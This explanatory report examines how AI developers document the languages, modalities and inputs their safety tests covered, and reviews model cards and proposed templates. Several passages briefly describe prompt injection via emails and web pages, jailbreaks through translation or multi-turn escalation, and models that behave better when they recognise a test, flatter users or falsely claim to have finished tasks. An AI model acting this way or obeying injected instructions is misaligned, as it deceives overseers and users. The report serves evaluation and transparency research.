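# Declaring which languages, modalities and inputs AI safety tests covered

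## What a declaration of tested coverage contains

AI developers test their models for safety before release and publish some of the results. In a common kind of test, the developer gives a model several hundred or several thousand harmful requests and counts how often it refuses. Each request is in a particular language and is typed, spoken or shown in a picture. A reader who knows only that a model "passed safety testing" cannot tell whether the result applies to someone speaking Swahili or only to someone typing English.

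A coverage declaration is a written statement of the languages, modalities (forms of input or output, such as text, images, audio and video) and kinds of input on which a developer ran its safety tests. It also states what the developer left out. It would at least show, for example, whether anyone had tested Swahili speech. People disagree about whether developers should have to write one and who should get to read it.

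Without a declaration of tested coverage, readers of a safety claim may not know which languages were tested. Anthropic's (2026) public summary of its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 reports that the model responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections that it was given. The summary gives the number of requests, their topic and the two settings in which Anthropic ran the test, but not the language.

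### Safety claims and the documents they appear in

A safety claim is a statement that a model behaves safely in some respect, for example that it refuses a class of harmful requests. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power routinely state the scope of their safety claims. They write safety cases, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines as structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on US Department of Defense principles, includes the scope in the claim itself: the system will work without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". By that standard, the claim that a model passed safety testing is incomplete unless it states the scope.

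Safety claims about AI models mostly appear in model cards and system cards. A model card is a short document on a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer release document on a deployed model, its safeguards and its safety tests. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea of system cards. The argument for them is that risk arises in the whole product, not just in the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that developers use the two names loosely, and many "model cards" describe parts of the surrounding system.

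A coverage declaration has to state whether the developer tested the model alone or the system built around it, because the results can differ. Anthropic's system card *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests through the API, the direct connection that software developers use, and to 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds standing instructions.

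The EU AI Act defines a conformity assessment, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements. The provider or an outside body carries it out. General-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many distinct tasks and go into many systems, have a separate route. Signatories of the EU code of practice send the AI Office a Model Report on systemic risks before placing a model on the market.

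### What the original model card proposal asked for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), the paper that gave model cards their name, already contains much of what a coverage declaration needs. It recommends that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. In this record, the maker states the model's intended purpose, users and conditions of use. The maker also lists uses that are out of scope, such as using a text classifier on very short texts.

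The card next lists factors, which is Mitchell and colleagues' term for anything that could foreseeably change how well the model works. These include groups of people, the instruments that capture the input (a camera or a microphone) and the environment, such as poor light. The maker lists everything likely to matter under "relevant factors" and the factors it reports results on under "evaluation factors". If the two lists differ, the maker has to explain why. The relevant factors missing from the second list are the untested part, so a card that follows the proposal already contains a small coverage declaration.

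"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a smile detector. The card lists age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as relevant factors, but the evaluation covers only age and gender because the public dataset had labels for nothing else. The card's caveats include the absence of race and skin type. The card also identifies the test data and breaks the results down by factor and by combinations of factors. This breakdown shows that when the detector marked an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, which a single overall score would have hidden.

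Mitchell and colleagues' two example model cards each describe a classifier with one task. Language would be one more factor on such a card, and developers don't have to include it. Google's *Explore a model card*, a guide to what the cards typically contain, has entries for inputs and outputs, intended usage, limitations and safety evaluation, but none for the languages of the tests. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed a template with such a field. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card depends on the integrity of its writer, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones.

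### Four lists of languages

Readers can easily take one list of languages for another. A developer could draw up at least four for the same model:

- languages in the training data
- supported languages, in which the developer says the model is meant to be used
- languages in which the developer tested safety
- languages in which those tests gave acceptable results

The training list is usually the longest. *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind's card for a family of open models, reports training on more than 140 languages. A list that long will include low-resource languages, which have little text or labelled data for training and testing, and a language can be on the list even if it made up little of the training data. The card also reports "out-of-the-box support" for more than 35 languages, but its opening paragraph refers to "multilingual support in over 140 languages", so even a careful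 reader could take either number as the count of supported languages.

Neither number is a count of the languages in which Google DeepMind tested safety. The company reports minimal policy violations in the card's safety results but names no languages. Dhar and colleagues had the same difficulty with evaluations in general when they tried to fill in their template for existing models. The release blog for Qwen3, a Chinese open model, listed 119 training languages but did not clearly identify which ones were evaluated. Google's documentation for Gemini Flash 2.0 listed languages the model was "trained to work on", which does not show whether the model was tested in them.

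Lists of tested languages tend to be short. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry body's brief on testing for weapons and hacking risks, reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 spoken languages. Anthropic names the languages used in Fable 5.1's single-turn safety tests (one request and one reply each): Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

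Anthropic does not list there which languages had acceptable results, because it pools all seven into one figure, the 94.67% above. A pooled figure can hide a weak result in one language. If every language contributed the same number of prompts, six languages at 97.1% and one at 80% would give the same average. The unsafe-response rate, the share of test prompts to which the model gives a harmful answer, would then be about 3% in six languages and 20% in the seventh. These per-language figures are hypothetical and there is no sign that Fable 5.1 has such a gap, but the pooled result cannot rule one out. To check, a reader needs the result for each language. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results by language, and where relevant by dialect or script, instead of as a single aggregate score. The developer would also have to publish the threshold for an acceptable result.

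### Modalities and the mix of inputs

The same four lists exist for modalities, and Gemma 4 is again an example. Its training data included text, images and audio. Every size accepts text and images and can process video as a series of frames, and the three smallest also accept audio. The safety results refer to text and image prompts but not to audio, so a company building a voice assistant on one of the small models would be using a supported modality for which those results include no findings.

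The labels need some care. Anthropic counts voice dictation as text input for its Claude models, which is a reasonable way to describe the models. But a transcribed request can contain errors that a typed test prompt does not, so a test on typed Swahili may not fully cover dictated Swahili.

Inputs in the same language and modality can still differ in topic, dialect, length, number of turns and use of tools. The mix of inputs a model receives is called the input distribution. A test set in formal written Arabic leaves out the Arabic that people speak in Cairo or Casablanca. Many users switch between two languages within a sentence or type Hindi in Latin letters, and the Frontier Model Forum lists both among the ways attackers get requests past safety filters. A harmful instruction may appear deep inside a long document. A model that uses tools may read a web page with hidden instructions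 in a language that English-centred screening misses.

The number of turns tested can matter a great deal. In Anthropic's child safety tests through the API, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single-turn harmful requests. In multi-turn tests, where a simulated user steers the conversation step by step towards a harmful goal, the model behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of conversations. Anthropic grades the two tests differently, so the extra turns may not account for the whole gap. Still, if Anthropic declared only "child safety, seven languages", readers would not know that the model did worse in the longer conversations. Anthropic does not say which languages the multi-turn tests covered.

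A coverage declaration shows readers which languages, modalities and inputs the tests covered, so they can tell which claims about a system's behaviour are predictions. It does not establish how well the test results predict behaviour outside the test, which researchers call external validity.

### An invented example with 90 combinations

Suppose a developer's model supports 30 languages and three input modalities (text, images and audio), so customers could use it in 90 combinations of language and modality. The developer tested safety on text in eight languages and on images only in English, and ran no safety tests on audio.

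| Input modality | Supported languages | Languages with a safety test | Languages without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| Images | 30 | 1 (English) | 29 |
| Audio | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Combinations in total | 90 | 9 | 81 |

A developer that tested text in eight languages but images only in English can truthfully write "tested in 8 languages" and "tested on text and images". Together, these statements mislead, because readers will probably assume that the developer tested both text and images in all eight languages, or 16 combinations. The developer tested only nine, leaving out images in the seven other languages.

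Mitchell and colleagues asked for results on combinations of factors because of this kind of mistake. They cite Emma DeGraffenreid, who was part of a failed 1976 lawsuit accusing General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were all White and the Black factory workers were all men, so counting women and Black people separately hid the lack of Black women.

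An accurate declaration for the invented model would fit in a paragraph. It would name the eight languages the developer tested with text, say that it tested images only in English, and state that it tested no text in the other 22 languages, no images in the other 29, and no audio. It would also specify the model version, whether the tests ran on the bare model or the finished product, and whether they used single requests or long conversations. If the developer also gave a result for each of the nine tested combinations, the reader would have the fourth list as well as the third.

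The tests covered nine of the table's 90 combinations, or 10%. Typed English might account for most of what customers send, in which case those nine cover far more than a tenth of actual use. But the 10% figure can also overstate coverage, because the table leaves out dialect, mixed languages, many turns, long documents and tool use. If each of these is added as simply present or absent, the 90 combinations become 2,880. No developer will test all of those, so any declaration has to stop at some level of detail.

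### Four positions on disclosure

One position is that developers should list everything they tested, by language and modality, and mark the gaps. Another is that they should declare which uses they support, and authorities should punish false claims. The European approach requires a developer to show a regulator that its tests fit the use it expects, whether or not it publishes a list. Opponents of publication want no lists, chiefly because a list of untested languages would show attackers which languages to try.

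## What developers now disclose about the coverage of safety tests

AI developers usually publish the topics of their safety tests, the number of prompts and the share of safe answers, but they name the languages less often. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the documents of 38 models that accept speech. The documents identified the language of a safety test for only 11 of the models, and for eight of those it was English alone.

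A gap in a document can mean that the developer ran no test, or that it ran one and left out the details. Anthropic reports that it measured what Claude Haiku 5.5 can do with chemical and biological weapons "using automated tests only", without the human experts and participants who also take part in tests of its most advanced models. But Anthropic's summary of the same model gives no language for its election test, so readers cannot tell whether it ran in one language or several. Below, "not tested" means that the developer says it ran no test, and "not stated" means that its documents do not show whether it ran one.

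### The documents of 38 speech models

Savoldi and colleagues at Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, reviewed these documents before building RedVox, a set of harmful and stereotyped test requests in five European languages. They looked for models that take speech and can answer open-ended instructions, as a chat assistant does, and left out single-task models such as OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes speech. Where a developer had released several versions, they took the latest. This gave them 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and four proprietary ones.

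They then searched each model's card and technical report for eight terms: "red teaming", "toxicity", "safety", "jailbreak", "responsible", "security", "fairness" and "attack". (Red teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around its refusals.) When they found a test, they recorded its languages and modalities, and whether it was automated, manual or both. They counted tests of fairness, toxicity and resistance to attack as safety tests, so a model could qualify easily.

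Even so, they recorded no safety test for 24 of the 38 models. Of the other 14, three had a test in more than one language, eight in English only, and three in a language the developer did not state. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 is among the 24, although its documents mention measures to make the model safe. If it is included, the documents of 15 models dealt with safety in some way.

The three models with multilingual tests make up the 8% that Savoldi and colleagues give as their main finding:

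- Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, in English, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German, Japanese and Chinese
- SeaLLMs-Audio, a model for Southeast Asia, in English, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese
- Raon Speech, from the South Korean company Krafton, in English and Korean

Across all 38 models, the documents name 12 languages, which do not include Hindi, Arabic or Swahili. Only one speech model has a documented safety test in Thai. Microsoft lists the most languages, but it has not released its test data, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. A long list also does not guarantee good results, and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal did poorly when Savoldi and colleagues tested it.

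All 11 models whose safety tests have a named language are open-weight. Of the four proprietary models, Google's Gemini 3 and Amazon's Nova 2.0 Sonic have safety tests in unstated languages, and the review found no safety test for xAI's Grok Voice Agent or gpt-realtime-2. Developer size does not explain the difference, because the 11 include models from Microsoft, Alibaba and Nvidia.

The review also shows which inputs the tests used. Gemini 3 has the same gap as Gemma 4. It accepts speech, but the safety tests that Savoldi and colleagues found for it used text and images. Qwen3-Omni, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accepts speech, images and video, but its recorded safety test used only English speech. Phi-4-Multimodal is the only one of the 38 with recorded safety tests on text, speech and images.

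These counts are based on documents and may understate how much testing developers did. A keyword search can miss a test that the developer described in other words. Savoldi and colleagues also use a dash in their results table for both "not applicable" and "not reported", so a dash doesn't show that a developer skipped a test. Large companies may well have tested speech in many languages and published nothing about it.

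### Ten models compared

The table compares ten models. The entries for Claude come from Anthropic's own documents, and the others come from Savoldi and colleagues' review. Where the review gives no publication date for a developer's document, the table uses the year of the review.

| Model | Date | Languages of safety tests | Inputs or settings of safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (system card) | September 2026 | Seven for single requests, with pooled results; not stated for long conversations | Single requests, long conversations, coding, computer use |
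| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (public summary) | September 2026 | Not stated | Paired political requests, simulated sessions, factual questions, programming tasks |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (public summary) | October 2026 | Not stated | Single requests, long conversations, coding, computer use |
| Gemini 3 | Reviewed 2026 | Not stated | Text and images |
| Gemma 4 | Reviewed 2026 | Not stated | Text and images |
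| Nova 2.0 Sonic | Reviewed 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| gpt-realtime-2 | Reviewed 2026 | No safety test reported | No safety test reported |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2025 | Eight | Text, speech and images |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2025 | English | Speech |
| Kimi-Audio | 2025 | English | Speech |

Some of these models already have successors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out on 9 November, ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1. With releases this frequent, a coverage statement is of little use unless it identifies the exact version.

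The rows for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 describe short public summaries, and Anthropic refers readers to the full system cards for the rest. The summaries still matter because many customers will read nothing longer. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long.

### How coverage varies within one release

A developer may describe one of its safety tests in detail and another hardly at all. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic names seven languages in which it tested single-turn harmful requests. It also reports the model's multilingual performance on two benchmarks, GMMLU and MILU, in the chapter on capabilities. Those benchmarks measure how well the model answers questions, and a model that does well on them in a language may still fail to refuse harmful requests in it. Anthropic also warns in the card that the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

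Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of that document, reports that responses to harmful requests differed very little between the same seven languages. They differed much more between topics. Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests overall, compared with 99.27% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Almost the whole gap came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%.

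Anthropic gives a similar breakdown for attacks on agents, which are models that act on a computer for the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes, attackers succeeded against Haiku 5.5 within 15 attempts in 7.1% of cases. Anthropic divides this figure by setting:

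- 0.2% in coding
- 4.0% in tool use
- 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen

Haiku 5.5's developer reports that the risk when the model clicks through websites is more than three times the overall figure. For Fable 5.1, the developer gives only a combined figure for all seven languages, so someone who wants to use the model in Hindi can't see the result for that language.

In the same comparison, Anthropic names in one sentence three models from other developers (Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3) that did not take the screen-based tasks. It also explains in one sentence that, unless it notes otherwise, its agent tests measure the model without the extra safeguards in its products.

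The coverage of the bias tests is less clear. Anthropic tested Sonnet 5.5 for political bias with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Both prompts in a pair request the same kind of help, but from opposing political viewpoints. Anthropic's example is a request about healthcare written once from a Democratic and once from a Republican point of view. Another Claude model checks whether the two answers have similar depth and quality. Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% through the API and 99.0% on the claude.ai website. The summary does not mention the language of the prompts or the politics of any country besides the United States, so a reader in India cannot tell whether the result covers arguments between Indian parties.

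Anthropic describes its tests of dangerous capabilities by task and by participant. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the newest system card's account of biology tests in which teams worked on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic does not make clear what result would have crossed its next risk threshold. Readers need that information as much as they need the list of tests.

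The Fable 5.1 card lists four sets of hacking tasks: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. The language of the prompts may matter less in these capability tests, because they measure the most a model can do, and testing in the model's strongest language may be enough to show that. Language matters more when testing the filters that block dangerous requests, because an attacker can write in any language the model understands.

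Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* groups its tests by type of risk. It starts with catastrophic risks, which cover chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. It then treats content safety and general behaviour as additional considerations, outside the company's formal framework for advanced AI. Meta's main conclusion, that the remaining risks are acceptable, applies only to Muse Spark's deployment within Meta AI, its assistant. A business that put the same model into a different product could not rely on that conclusion without further checks.

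Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) also distinguishes between risk before and after the company added protections. Meta writes that the model reached its "high risk" threshold without them. With the protections in place, it rates the remaining risk as "moderate or lower" in every domain. Readers could easily miss this distinction, so anyone who quotes either rating needs to say whether it describes the model with or without protections.

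### Where the test prompts come from

Developers say more about how they obtained their prompts than about which languages the prompts are in. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election-related requests, which it based on patterns in real use. In the multi-turn version, another AI model played the user, following instructions from Anthropic's policy experts. Haiku 5.5 behaved appropriately throughout 99% of these conversations via the API and 98% on claude.ai.

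Prompts based on real use should resemble what users will send the model after release, including the mix of languages. Anthropic does not say in its summary whether the 600 requests kept that mix. If its staff noted the common patterns and then wrote every request in English, the test would cover realistic topics without a realistic mix of languages.

Some tests contain no human prompts. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattering the user or falsely claiming to have finished a task. In one of the prompt injection tests of Haiku 5.5, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had trained against earlier Claude models, made 200 attempts at each of 54 coding and computer scenarios. Fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded. It had succeeded in 58% of its attempts on coding tasks against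 Haiku 4.5.

OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation that used records of more than 54,000 actual internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour (acting against what its developer or user intends) as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because these were all coding tasks from inside one company, the result is good evidence about programming at OpenAI but weaker evidence about, say, medical questions in Portuguese.

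The realism of the prompts also matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with a real user. In its longer safety document on Astra, OpenAI lists this evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests. Two developers could therefore declare the same languages, modalities and number of turns but have evidence of different strength if one set of prompts was recognisably artificial.

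### Results that rest on another document or model

Developers sometimes rely partly on another model's test results when they assess a new model. Anthropic found Sonnet 5.5 less capable than Opus 5.5 on most of its tests. Opus 5.5 had stayed below the company's higher thresholds for weapons and autonomy, so Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 did too. It reasoned the same way about Haiku 5.5, although that model beat two larger ones on part of one test, which involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences.

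This is a sensible way to save effort when the question is the most harm a model could do. It would not work for refusals, because a weaker model can be easier to talk into complying with a harmful request. Anthropic tests refusals separately for each model. It also tested Haiku 5.5 for hidden misbehaviour, reasoning that a less capable model can still act in ways its developer did not intend. A reader who wants to see the evidence for the weapons finding on Sonnet 5.5 also has to look up the tests of Opus 5.5.

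Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro for known limitations, acceptable usage and the approach to safety evaluation. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes a notice that the company may update its cards from time to time, for example with new evaluations. If Google DeepMind revised the older card, it would also change the published account of how it tested the newer model, and readers would need a dated list of revisions to notice the change. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview has such a list, with four corrections made the day after publication, including one to a quotation that Anthropic had attributed to the wrong model.

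Meta ran new tests for Muse Spark Contemplating, a version of Muse Spark in which several agents work on one problem. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the three catastrophic risks again and concludes that the risk levels are the same as for Muse Spark.

### What developers have in common and where they differ

Developers of open-weight models often mention safety in their model cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, as of 11 January 2026. Of these models, 498 had a model card and 376 (75.2%) had a card with some safety-specific content. The researchers searched the cards for terms from a list of AI risks by the US standards agency NIST. Information security came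 up most often, in 288 cards, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 256 and harmful bias in 183.

That 75% is about twice the share of speech models with a recorded safety test, but the two reviews used different criteria. Chae and colleagues could count a general warning as safety content, while Savoldi and colleagues looked for tests. Chae and colleagues also criticize many cards for warning that the model "may generate harmful content" without describing how anyone tested it, what went wrong or which attacks made the safeguards fail. A reader can't learn from such a warning which languages were tested.

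How much safety information a model card contains depends mostly on its developer. Chae and colleagues found more safety terms in cards from Meta and Google than in those from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, which accounts for almost a fifth of the 500 studied. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how thoroughly its developer documented safety. Customers have apparently not pushed developers to disclose more, at least not by downloading the better-documented models.

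Anthropic and Meta both organize their safety results by type of harm, and the NIST list that Chae and colleagues used is organized the same way. Each type of harm has its own heading, so a regular reader would notice if one were missing. Most of these documents have no heading for languages, so a developer can omit them without an obvious gap.

The developers differ most in how they treat gaps in test coverage. Anthropic sometimes says what it did not test, as with the human biology trials for Haiku 5.5, but it does so test by test rather than in one list. When Meta introduced its safety reports, it promised more generally to share "where our evaluations fell short" and how it closed those gaps. Google DeepMind refers readers to an earlier model's card for the known limitations of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers of the speech models usually publish nothing about safety tests.

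## The case for listing every language and modality tested

Researchers at several institutions want developers to publish the lists that most of these documents lack. Dhar and colleagues want every evaluation report to list the languages tested, because a claim of multilingual support does not show which ones those were. Other researchers could then repeat the tests in the same languages. Dhar and colleagues consider reporting evaluations part of releasing a model responsibly and "not a marketing exercise".

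In *Translating Safety*, Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024) at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, called reporting on language coverage "critical" because a gap in coverage may also be a safety gap or a vulnerability. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), also from Cohere, advises policymakers to encourage developers to report which languages each family of models supports and how well it performs in each. It also advises them to have someone review published reports and record which languages have safety measures.

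Savoldi and colleagues have since done such a survey for speech models. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) is a similar, systematic review of the research literature. It found that English dominated the benchmarks, training methods and studies of attacks, and that low-resource languages had very little of each.

Peppin and colleagues don't think a list of supported languages is enough. Text from the web usually contains several languages, so almost any model learns a little of many, and it is unclear when that amounts to support. They think it is more useful to know how much effort a developer put into each language and what the developer's tests of performance and safety found. For example, the French company Mistral claimed to support only a handful of languages, but multilingual users relied on its models heavily compared with models that other groups had built for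 many languages. Cohere has an interest here, because it would compare well on any published list. Its research lab makes the Aya models, one of which covers 101 languages.

Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, ask for the most detail. If a model card reports evaluation "across 14 languages", they want the developer to describe the language slice (the part of the test set in one language) behind any claim about a particular language. The description would give three things:

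- its size
- its origin, such as native speakers or machine translation
- its verification, meaning who checked the prompts and how

Onuoha and colleagues make this request after auditing 20 datasets, in which a large total often hid a small or poorly checked subset. They would accept some omissions if a sentence said what was missing and why. For example, some dataset creators have only one person label each abusive text, to spare others from reading it, and so can't report how often labellers agree.

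Most of these proposals are requests rather than drafts of a legal duty. Dhar and colleagues come closest to proposing a duty because they want processes to enforce reporting formats, but they don't specify who would run those processes.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

Leaving aside what the lists would cost and whether they would help attackers, the case for them depends on four claims:

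1. Readers infer more testing than took place.
2. Only the developer knows what it left out.
3. A company that builds on the model can respond to a stated gap by testing it or by restricting its product.
4. A visible gap puts pressure on the developer to fill it.

Onuoha and colleagues write that someone who sees "evaluated across N languages" will reasonably infer testing nearly as rigorous as the testing in English. This is plausible, but nobody cited here has measured what readers infer. It would help to run an experiment that Dhar and colleagues propose, which would show people short and long versions of a report and check whether they can find the test conditions and recognise unsupported claims.

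*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing evidence. It reports interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. The policy specialists said that people in their field have little time to piece together technical details. Someone in a hurry may well read too much into a list of languages, but the interviews were about what readers need, not what they believe.

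There is better evidence that outsiders can't see what a developer left out. Reuel and colleagues collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. In the 180 pairs where both the developer and an outsider had reported one, the developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders gave 16.6% of them. These settings do not include language, so the direct evidence on language is still Savoldi and colleagues' finding that three speech models had safety tests whose languages were not stated.

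Outsiders can also run their own tests, and Reuel and colleagues found independent reporting more common for safety benchmarks than for general ones. A researcher in Nigeria can test how a model responds to harmful requests in Hausa, but she can't find out whether the developer did so before releasing it.

The third claim is true in principle. A company that knows nobody tested Thai can pay for a test, add a filter or leave Thai out of its product. Peppin and colleagues add that governments could run their own tests in the languages a developer says it supports. But none of these researchers observed a company or a government doing so because of a disclosure. An interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that "it's huge" how much time their system saves, but that remark doesn't show that the system changed a decision.

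Chae and colleagues acknowledge legal research finding that mandatory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, often fail to inform people. They reply that those disclosures were for consumers, while the readers of model cards are technically capable developers. That seems right for a bank with its own testing team, but less convincing for a three-person company that rents a model and employs nobody who reads Thai. Chae and colleagues also leave open whether better documentation reduces misuse, and suggest comparing misuse across models with more and less complete documentation.

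The claim about pressure is mostly conjecture. Chae and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's popularity and its safety documentation, which counts against it. But Onuoha and colleagues note that developers have largely fixed a weakness that researchers publicised in 2023, in which an attacker translates a single harmful request into a low-resource language. Multi-turn attacks, which are harder to benchmark, still often work. This fits the idea that developers fix what others measure. However, an empty row in a table may not have the same effect as a published attack, which is much more embarrassing.

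Pressure could also produce poor tests. A developer that wants to add a language to its list with little effort can machine-translate 50 prompts and run them. Chae and colleagues worry about this kind of "safetywashing", in which an organisation improves its safety documents without improving safety. The details that Onuoha and colleagues ask for would make such tests easier to spot.

### EvalCards

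EvalCards, the template from Dhar and colleagues, is a short summary of a model's evaluations. They designed it after reviewing 68 papers on how developers report them. It has six parts:

- modalities evaluated, for input and for output, so that readers of a result for a model that accepts images and text know whether the test used both
- languages evaluated, as a number and a list
- capability evaluations, with the benchmark, the scoring method, the score and the way of prompting
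- safety evaluations, with the same details
- risk assessments by third parties, with the assessor's name, the result and a link
- footnotes from the developer

The card lists languages and modalities only once, at the top. The safety results have no column for language, so a card for the invented 30-language model would again seem to report image tests in all eight tested languages. Listing the language and modality in each row of the safety results instead would solve this.

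Dhar and colleagues used technical reports, model cards, blog posts and code repositories to fill in cards for three models. They entered "N.A." where they found no public information.

| Model | Inputs | Languages evaluated | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct | Text | English | Average score of 80.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Text | 63 languages | None found |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | Text, images, video, audio | None found | None found |

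OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has the shortest list of languages and the only safety score. Someone who wants to use it in Portuguese can see from the list that the results don't apply. The safety score is less informative than the language field because it averages six datasets and the developer didn't report results for each one, so Dhar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model did worse on toxicity than on bias, for example.

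The card for Qwen3-4B-Base lists 63 languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Thai, which Dhar and colleagues identified by checking which languages the cited benchmarks contain. A customer could easily take the list as a sign that the model is safe to use in Swahili, but the card reports no safety tests in any language. Cards therefore need separate fields for the coverage of capability tests and the coverage of safety tests.

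Alibaba's model is a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, and a developer may reasonably save its safety tests for the finished version. A separate field could record that no languages were tested for safety and give the reason. The card also doesn't connect any of the 63 languages to any of its 11 capability benchmarks, so even a reader who only wants to know how well the model answers in Swahili can't find a score.

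Google's launch post for Gemini Flash 2.0 described a review by an internal safety committee but didn't give its findings or methods. The researchers' card for the model includes an audio benchmark labelled as covering 21 languages, yet lists the languages evaluated as "N.A." On the Qwen3 card, the same researchers counted the languages in the benchmarks, which would have given Gemini at least 21. If two cards by the same team can differ like this, developers filling in their own will differ more, so the template needs a written rule for when a language counts as evaluated.

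The entry "N.A." also doesn't distinguish "not tested" from "not stated". Outsiders can't tell which applies, but developers can, so a form for developers should offer the two as separate answers. Dhar and colleagues call their format preliminary and say its usefulness still needs testing.

### Evaluation Cards

Reuel and colleagues published the similarly named Evaluation Cards in June 2026. Software generates the cards by combining benchmark descriptions, records of test runs and model details from existing databases. The researchers chose this approach because evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand.

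Their system adds four signals to the published results:

- whether an outsider has the settings needed to repeat the test
- how complete the documentation is
- who reported the result, and which known risks the benchmark carries
- whether results from different sources are comparable

The system shows readers which details are missing. The version for non-specialists, for example, includes the notice "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The system does not give grades, pass marks or rankings.

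The benchmark's description has fields for language and modality. The record of a test run has fields for the evaluator, the number of samples and several settings, but not for language. Suppose a developer uses only the English and French parts of a benchmark that covers 30 languages. The benchmark's description would still list all 30, and the standard fields of the run would not show that only two were tested. The system lets a result refer to a subset of a benchmark, so a French score could have its own entry, but only if the developer reports it separately.

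The software also relies on published information. The language field comes from automatically generated benchmark descriptions, which exist for 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Across all 635, the median benchmark has 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues look for. Their system is good at showing that information is missing from the public record, but it cannot supply the languages of a test that a developer has not published.

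### The safety card for open-weight models

Chae and colleagues' safety card is a long form that the developer of an open-weight model fills in at release. The developer describes how the model behaved in five situations: direct harmful requests, paraphrased ones, role-play, gradual escalation over several turns, and jailbreaks. The developer also states the size of the test set, the date, and whether people or another model judged the answers.

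Much of the rest consists of boxes to tick. Only a few items, such as whether the model reveals its standing instructions, offer "not tested" as an answer. If a developer leaves the box for "Resists translation-based bypasses" empty, readers can't tell whether the model failed or wasn't tested.

Near the end, the form has a section on gaps. It includes a blank space for whatever the developer did not evaluate, and boxes for the following:

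- safety across languages, if "not systematically tested"
- safety across modalities, if "not comprehensively tested"
- use with tools or as an agent, if not evaluated

No field lists the languages the developer tested. A company that tested only English and one that tested 25 of its 30 supported languages could both truthfully tick the first box. Benchmark scores are optional because Chae and colleagues prioritize a model's origins, such as which other models produced its training data.

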